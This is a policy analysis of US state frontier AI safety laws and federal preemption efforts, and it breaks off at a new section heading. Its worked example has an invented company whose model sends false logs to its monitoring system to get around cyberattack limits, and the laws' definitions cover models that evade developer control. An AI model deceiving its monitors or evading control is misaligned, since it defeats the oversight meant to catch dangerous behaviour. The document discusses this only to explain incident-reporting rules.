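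California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What the three laws have in common

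New York's rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) both repeat long passages of the California statute word for word. The bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces the California text in *SB 53* (2025).

All three laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A company running 10,000 chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 116 days. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue (including affiliates) in the previous year.

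The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
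- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrow. It would not cover a model that gave bad medical advice to a hundred people, one at a time, or a biased hiring tool. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, such as how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

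None of the laws sets a required level of safety for models. Each developer chooses its own limits, and the state can fine it for breaking them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing before it releases any model that could help someone make a pathogen. If it skipped the tests, it would break the law. But it could drop the promise first, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This might embarrass the developer, but the laws do not require anyone to approve the change.

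Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. But the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking those fines.

### Where they differ

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
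| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
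| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as above |

The audit is the largest difference. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a developer that carefully followed a weak framework could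 still pass.

California's SB 53 has no such yearly requirement, but in September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). If California and Illinois adopted different tests of independence, a developer might struggle to find one auditor acceptable to both.

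The laws also differ in how they protect whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that a report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois has similar protection for such employees and also bars retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so a safety engineer in New York would have to rely on other laws.

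### One incident under three laws

Suppose Larkspur, an invented company in San Francisco, has $2 billion in revenue and sells a frontier model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, its engineers find signs that the model has been sending false logs to the system that monitors it, to get around limits on cyberattacks. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, they are certain that it has.

Larkspur decides that this is a critical safety incident, although nobody has been hurt. All three laws count a model's deception of its developer as one if the model uses the deception to subvert monitoring, the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

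In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the signs on Monday were enough, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. New York's law gives 72 hours from either that point or the company's determination that an incident occurred. It doesn't specify which applies when they differ, so a careful lawyer would use the earlier one. California allows 15 days from discovery, which means 16 March if Larkspur discovered the incident on Monday.

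Larkspur can write one report that gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. It has to send the report by Thursday morning to Illinois's emergency management agency, Illinois's attorney general and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It can send a copy to California's Office of Emergency Services at the same time. If it had found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws would have required it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

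If Larkspur told nobody, it could owe up to $1 million in each state, for a total of $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. If it did the same thing again, the maximum would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois charge up to $3 million for later violations.

If the model were unreleased and ran only on computers in California, Larkspur would owe New York no report, because the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Illinois's section on incidents has no such limit. Read literally, it would require a report even on a model that had never been used in Illinois, and Larkspur might challenge that in court.

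Most of Larkspur's extra work is duplication, such as sending the same quarterly summary to three agencies. As the laws are written, it can obey all of them at once by meeting the shortest deadline, hiring the auditor that Illinois requires and using a single framework everywhere. They are therefore unlike a set of state coupler laws that required incompatible equipment.

The California and New York laws could come to differ. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements. If California's legislature raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations and New York kept the old one, a developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ would be covered only in New York, though it could still obey both laws.

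### When a federal standard would be enough

All three laws let a developer meet a federal standard instead of some state duties, if the state has designated that standard as good enough. Breaking the federal standard would then also violate state law.

In California and New York, the option covers only incident reports. A developer that used it would still have to give both states a safety framework and quarterly summaries, and send New York a copy of every incident report it sent to the federal government. Illinois would let a federal standard replace any part of its act, but only if the standard required independent audits as well as incident reports.

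If Congress required incident reports within 15 days but not audits, California could accept the federal rule in place of its own reporting rule. New York and Illinois would probably refuse, because their deadlines are much shorter. If Congress chose 72 hours instead, New York could accept the rule too, but Illinois still could not unless the rule also required audits.

This is a voluntary substitute for preemption, and Congress could override the state laws whether or not the federal standard met their conditions. California's statute provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and Illinois also preempt their own local governments. SB 53 displaces local laws on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted in 2025 or later, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

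### Massachusetts and Michigan

Massachusetts may go further than Illinois. In July 2026, its Senate added AI rules to a bill that the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) describes as a borrowing package. The rules would require independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) that developers would have to publish the findings, but that the state could not use them to halt AI development.

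These reviewers would assess how dangerous the models were, regardless of the developer's own framework. One version of the text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224*, would also have them assess how far the models could automate AI research. A company with a weak framework might pass an Illinois audit and still get a bad review in Massachusetts.

It is unclear whether the rules will pass. The House voted 148–2 on 8 July to approve a version of the bill without them (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). A committee from both chambers began negotiating on 30 July and had not finished by 3 December. If the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill dies.

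In Michigan, Republican state representative Sarah Lightner introduced HB 4668 in 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the bill among the signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. Michigan was not among the states with frontier laws in AEI's October 2026 report.

### Colorado's act and laws on particular uses

Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, dealt instead with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It had no threshold for computing power, so it could apply to a bank's small credit-scoring model. The act would cover Larkspur's much more powerful model only if someone used it for such a decision.

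The act could therefore affect more businesses than the frontier laws. Companies objected, and in 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Lawmakers were still arguing in 2026 over how to narrow it.

Most state AI laws are narrower than Colorado's. Fu and Phillips-Robins counted 107 AI laws of all kinds for 2024. None was a frontier law, because the first frontier law came in September 2025.

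A count of state AI laws is a poor measure of the patchwork, because fifty identical laws would cause a company less trouble than two incompatible ones. It also does not show how much the laws affect any one company, since a law on political advertising may matter a great deal to a campaign consultant and hardly at all to a hospital. Most of the laws counted are not about frontier developers, so the total is weak evidence of a burden on them.

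### How much the differences cost

Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier laws are a patchwork. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. The same month, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the three frontier laws "substantially harmonized" and said they had effectively created a national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center similarly says the laws appear to be intentionally coordinated.

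The texts support the second view, though they would not have a year earlier. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the California, New York and Michigan bills and concluded from their differences that debates over AI governance were not settled. New York's bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, while California's focused on transparency and whistleblowers.

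Since then, all three frontier laws have been enacted, and New York has repealed its original text, dropped the ban on releases and adopted most of California's wording. Illinois then used the same definitions and added an audit requirement. The Carnegie assessment is good evidence of how much the states' texts differed at first, but it describes a version of the RAISE Act that never took effect.

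This agreement makes compliance easier, but it also lets the strictest state set the standard for everyone. A developer that has hired an auditor for Illinois will probably use the same procedures in Texas, where voters might like the result but did not elect the legislators who chose it.

OpenAI makes the most concrete complaint about cost. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking apart and reassembling the engine. OpenAI also warns that the Massachusetts reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry legislators.

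Fowler makes two different objections, confusion and delay. One national law would remove the confusion that comes from having different laws, but it would cause just as much delay if it required the same frequent reviews. His evidence is a prediction about a bill his company opposes. Anthropic, which would face the same reviews, called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country."

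OpenAI wants other states to follow Illinois, which is also some evidence that it can tolerate the existing laws. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The cost of duplication under the current texts is probably modest. Suppose a large developer already complies in California, and each extra filing costs $20,000 in staff and lawyers' time. Quarterly summaries for New York and Illinois add eight filings a year, and registration adds three every two years. The total is $190,000 a year, or about 0.04% of $500 million in annual revenue.

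Fees could cost more, because New York and Illinois both charge large developers for administering their laws. If each state spent $5 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each developer would pay a total of $2 million a year. A single federal office might do the work for less, though it might also do more work and charge more.

These estimates leave out executives' time, legal disputes and the audit itself. They also hold only if the states keep accepting the same documents. If New York and California required different risk tests, developers would have to repeat expensive technical work as well as paperwork. Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028, so it will be some time before anyone can compare actual costs with the estimates.

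## Orders, lawsuits and bills against state AI laws

By the start of December 2026, no federal order, lawsuit or bill had displaced any part of California's SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws based on it. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Republicans were promoting a new version by that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress did not pass that either, and President Trump then tried to act without Congress.

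### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, on 11 December 2025. He complained in it that different state rules made compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states made companies build "ideological bias" into their models and that some regulated conduct outside their borders. The only law he singled out was Colorado's.

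He then gave federal officials a list of tasks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a late-November review of the year's federal actions, covers some of their progress.

| Official | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to sue over state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
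| Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No list in Broadband Breakfast's review |
| Commerce Secretary | Deny some broadband money to states with listed laws | 11 March 2026 | Depends on the list |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft on 1 July |
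| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Done on 20 March |

The FTC's draft came sixteen weeks late. A missing Commerce list would matter more, because the broadband penalty applies only to states whose laws are on the list, and the FCC's 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes it.

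The FCC's task is closest to SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information. But Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, which probably does not cover how a company tests an AI model. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let the FCC override state rules on how telephone companies wrote off their equipment when calculating local rates. Congress had left local telephone service to the states, and the FCC could not preempt their rules without power from Congress.

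### Why an order cannot preempt a state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, but not presidential orders. An executive order is an instruction to people who work for the president, and it can override a state law only if the Constitution or Congress gave the president that power.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact a consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, explaining that the president's duty to see that laws are faithfully executed "allows the President to execute the laws, not make them." Bush lost even with a treaty obligation and foreign relations supporting his order, and Trump had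 neither when he objected to Colorado's law.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made the same point four days after Trump's order, writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right, but most of the order avoids this problem by directing officials to sue, withhold money or ask Congress for a statute.

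Withholding money can keep a state from enforcing its AI law even if the law isn't preempted. The order tells agencies to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce theirs during the grant. If California signed such an agreement, SB 53 would remain law, but the state couldn't enforce it during the grant.

But Congress normally decides what states must do to get federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said such conditions had to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and drunk driving is plainly related to highways. The link between internet cables and AI safety reports is much weaker. To establish one, Trump's order requires the Commerce Department to explain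 how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. The order also limits the penalty to what federal law allows, which may not be much.

### Colorado changes its law before a court rules

The best-known lawsuits, brought by Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department, challenged Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

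The lawsuits may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but they don't fully explain why the legislature replaced the act, which it had already postponed in 2025. Because the legislature replaced the act, the suits produced no ruling that other states would have to take into account.

In its draft statement, the FTC relies on conflict preemption against laws like Colorado's. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC argues that a state that makes a company change a model's truthful answers is making the company deceive its customers.

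Suppose a company sells software that predicts which borrowers will repay their loans. It finds that the software rejects far more applicants from one ethnic group, and adjusts the scores to avoid breaking a state discrimination law. If it still advertises the adjusted scores as its most accurate predictions, it may be deceiving the banks that buy them. But it could obey both the state law and a law against deception by telling the banks about the adjustment. The two laws would directly conflict only if the state also required the company to hide the adjustment.

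A valid federal regulation can displace a conflicting state one, so EPIC went too far as a general rule when it told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. But a policy statement only explains how an agency reads a law, and a court would decide for itself whether the FTC Act conflicts with Colorado's law. The preemption theory also gives little basis for preempting SB 53, which doesn't tell developers what their models should say.

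By late November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had produced a court ruling.

### Melons, pork and frontier models

Trump's order also told the task force to argue that some state AI laws violate the dormant commerce clause. This argument does not depend on a federal AI law, so it is the most direct way for the administration to challenge SB 53 while Congress is deadlocked.

When a state law treats local and outside businesses alike, courts apply the *Pike* balancing test and strike the law down only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, decided in 1970, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state instead of at its existing plant 31 miles away in California. The company would have needed a new packing plant costing about $200,000. Arizona wanted the melons to carry its name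 to improve its growers' reputation. The Supreme Court thought this benefit too small to justify the cost.

The Court made such challenges harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns were outside California. The producers estimated that compliance would raise the cost of a pig by $13, or 9.2%.

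All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it controls what people do in other states, but they disagreed about balancing. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh the treatment of pigs against farmers' costs. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan were willing to balance but did not think the producers had alleged a large enough burden on interstate trade. The other four would have let the case continue. The producers therefore lost 5–4, even though six justices accepted balancing in principle.

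A frontier developer could argue that its position is worse than a pork producer's. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but a developer can't train part of a model under Illinois's rules and the rest under another state's. An Illinois audit covers the company's safety practices wherever its staff work, and customers outside Illinois would bear most of the cost.

The developer could also point to older rulings on trains and trucks that *Ross* left in place, including the one against Arizona's limits on train length. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks and Arkansas required straight ones, so a trucker driving from one state to the other had to change them. A model that people use across the country at the same moment may be more like the trucks in *Bibb* than the pork in *Ross*.

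California has good answers to this. SB 53 treats a developer in Seattle the same as one in San Francisco. The Court worried about Arizona's train limits partly because people who could not vote in Arizona paid for them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, where voters can remove legislators who burden the state's AI industry. The three frontier laws also don't conflict the way the mudguard laws did, since a developer can obey all of them by meeting the strictest.

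A judge would find it very hard to compare the costs and benefits. Suppose SB 53 costs developers $20 million a year. The smallest property loss that counts as a catastrophe under the law is just over $1 billion. On property damage alone, SB 53 would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a loss by two percentage points. But *Pike* refers to local benefits, so if 12% of the damage fell in California, the law would have to cut the chance by about 17 points. Nobody knows how much a published safety framework changes these odds, and a judge who couldn't weigh animal welfare against dollars would not find this comparison easier.

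The states have the better argument as long as their laws mostly require paperwork. A narrower challenge might succeed against Illinois's incident-reporting rule, which has no exception for a model that was never used in the state. Courts would also be more likely to strike down a future law that required developers to change the model itself, particularly if another state required a different change.

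The First Amendment, which limits government's power to make companies speak, may be a more serious threat to SB 53. Trump's order directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar material. A developer could argue that having to publish a risk assessment likewise forces it to give an opinion on a controversial subject. California could reply that it is asking for facts about a product, as regulators often do.

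### The federal government starts controlling releases

In June 2026, the administration began to exercise far more control over frontier models than SB 53 does. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The agencies would then design a system in which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered. The government could get access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

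*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argues that Trump would in any case have needed a statute, existing or new, to impose mandatory licensing lawfully.

But the government already had other powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. A ban on foreign users can force a developer to withdraw a model from everyone if it cannot quickly check each customer's nationality.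 Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence company RANE, reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think this process should become "the long-term default", but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

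The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Think tanks that agree include the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The label doesn't quite fit, because a licence normally has published conditions and a developer can appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its rules in early August but did not publish them. It was still refusing to release information about them in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

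But the analysts are right about the practical effect, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its best models for nineteen days has a strong reason to accept a nominally voluntary request.

None of this preempted state law, so a developer that gave federal officials early access to a model still had to publish a safety framework under SB 53. But it does weaken the administration's claim to want minimal regulation, since none of the three state frontier laws lets officials stop a release.

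### How the federal proposals compare

Congress can settle most of these questions by passing a statute. The proposals since 2025 differ greatly in how much state law they would remove and what they would replace it with.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal rule and enforcer | State laws saved | Expiry | What SB 53 would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that single out AI | None | Generally applicable laws | Ten years | All its duties on developers |
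| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" standard | Left to Congress | Child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI | Left to Congress | Probably most of its reporting duties |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, enforced by federal and state attorneys general | General laws, common-law claims, and rules on releasing and using AI | Three years | At least its rules on assessing models before release |
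| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Similar duties plus emergency orders, enforced by the Commerce Department and federal and state attorneys general | General laws, rules for users, protection of minors, and states' own use of AI | None | Frameworks, public reports and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope not public | A duty of care and a federal power to block models | Not public | Not public | Possibly everything |
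| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | A revised FRONTIER Act | More protective laws | Not settled | Only the parts weaker than federal law |

In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate made it a condition of new broadband funding, then removed it. California's SB 53 was not yet law, but the House version would have barred the state from enforcing it until 2035.

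The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports opposition from state officials, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin exaggerates that opposition because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to strike it once it was clearly going to fail. He is now helping to write the Senate's new draft.

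### The three-year draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they wanted greater uniformity and thought a law on such an important technology would last only if both parties wrote it.

They proposed a federal rule to replace the state ones. Its duties would apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the same figure as in SB 53. Licensed outside organisations would check every six months whether each developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Both the federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says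 this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

The fact sheet also says that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 but preempt other laws, such as California's rule on publishing summaries of training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself doesn't make this distinction. Under the bill, states couldn't enforce any of their laws that specifically regulate the development of a model, including SB 53.

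*The Great American AI Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines development as what a developer does before making a model available, including deciding whether the model is safe enough. State rules on activities "upon or after" release would survive. SB 53's requirement to assess models before release would therefore be preempted. But California could argue that a requirement to report an incident months after release is a rule about a deployed model. A developer might then have to report the same incident to both governments, although the sponsors clearly wanted a single standard.

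If the draft had become law on 1 March 2027, California would have lost its power to regulate model development that day. The first federal audit could have come as late as 1 March 2028, and the preemption, the frameworks and the audits would all have expired on 1 March 2030 unless Congress renewed them. Without renewal, California could have enforced SB 53 again. The deadline would have made Congress revisit the subject, but it would also have left developers unsure which rules would apply after three years.

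Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its preemption is so broad that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

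Bullock's judgement depends partly on what the states would otherwise do. The federal audits would be more demanding than Illinois's, which only check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. Someone might therefore reasonably prefer the draft if they expected states to copy Illinois and go no further, but not if they expected states to pass much stronger laws within three years.

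### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. According to a statement carried by Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments.

Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "new". If it means obligations created after the bill becomes law, California's SB 53 would survive, because it has been in force since January 2026. If it means obligations on top of the federal ones, California would lose any SB 53 requirements that go beyond the federal ones but might keep those that match.

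The sponsors evidently meant the clause to preempt SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But a court would start with the words of the bill, and one undefined word could lead to years of litigation.

SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive, since it doesn't concern a developer's own disclosures, audits or incident reports. Its survival matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. The June draft had one, but it protected people who reported violations of federal law, while SB 53 also protects people who report a serious danger to the public even when no law has been broken.

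The preemption would cover more companies than the federal duties would. It would apply to anyone who builds an AI model, but only "large" frontier developers would have to publish frameworks and hire auditors. To count as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months and earned more than $50 million. Larkspur, the invented company with $2 billion in yearly revenue, has to publish a framework under SB 53. If it had spent only $800 million on AI development, federal law would not require it to publish one, and on the sponsors' reading California could no longer require it either. It would still have to report incidents to federal officials and describe new models to the public.

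The bill lets the Commerce Department raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, neither the department nor a state could extend the bill's reporting rules to it without an act of Congress.

Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Section 9 covers SB 53, no government could make them publish a framework during that year. Similarly, the limit on train crews' hours that Congress passed in 1907 displaced state limits a year before it took effect.

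In other ways the bill is much stronger than SB 53. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would need outside assessors to judge whether their models' expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would set minimum standards for frameworks. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could therefore owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

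State attorneys general could sue over violations of federal law, but they would have less control than they do now. If the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. A state that thought federal officials were being too lenient with a developer could do little except ask the court to hear its concerns.

The bill would also replace the informal controls of June 2026. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The developer could get a hearing and later challenge the order in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other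 means.

This would give developers clearer rights than they had when Anthropic withdrew its models. However, it might not end the use of export controls, because an official could cite an ordinary security concern rather than an imminent catastrophe.

The bill bars state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but its list doesn't include outright bans on dangerous models. A state might therefore argue that it could forbid the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, even if it couldn't require the developer to have a safety framework. The developer would probably reply that such a ban was an obstacle to the federal system of emergency orders. That argument is reasonable, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

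### The Senate's draft and the move towards a floor

Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were working on a different plan in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report sourced to Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing those models. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

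The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so it is impossible to tell whether it would override all of SB 53 or only its reporting rules. They were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. A duty of care could protect the public more than a duty to publish, since a company can publish a bad plan. But a duty of care would be harder to apply, because a court would have to decide what a careful developer should have done.

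In a new outline of her bill on 19 November, Trahan instead called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. An outline for a SAFE AI Act would also keep stronger state laws.

Under a federal floor, somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. A 72-hour federal deadline for reporting an incident would clearly displace California's 15-day deadline. The comparison would be harder if a state required audits twice as often as federal law did but gave auditors less access to the developer's files. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one rule at a time, and the two methods might give different answers. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by naming the state laws it wanted to keep.

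Developers would gain less from a floor. Larkspur would still have to meet Illinois's deadlines and any stricter ones other states adopted later. It would have a federal rule in states with no frontier law, but it wouldn't have a single national standard.

### What can pass in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, its sponsors would have to introduce it again that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September.

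Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, as Smith notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). That helps Trahan's version, but Trump can veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favour light regulation. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome this result, but he is right that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

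A compromise is possible because the administration's position has changed. In December 2025, Trump wanted a minimally burdensome standard, but six months later his officials were deciding when companies could release their best models. The administration might accept tougher federal rules if they replaced state ones. Some Democrats might accept limited preemption in return for audits and a legal power to stop dangerous releases.

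Both sides also have reasons to wait. Democrats would give up state laws that already work without federal help, and the administration has shown that it can influence releases without a new statute. If they do not agree, SB 53 will stay in force and the New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January.

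## How far the railroad comparison holds for AI

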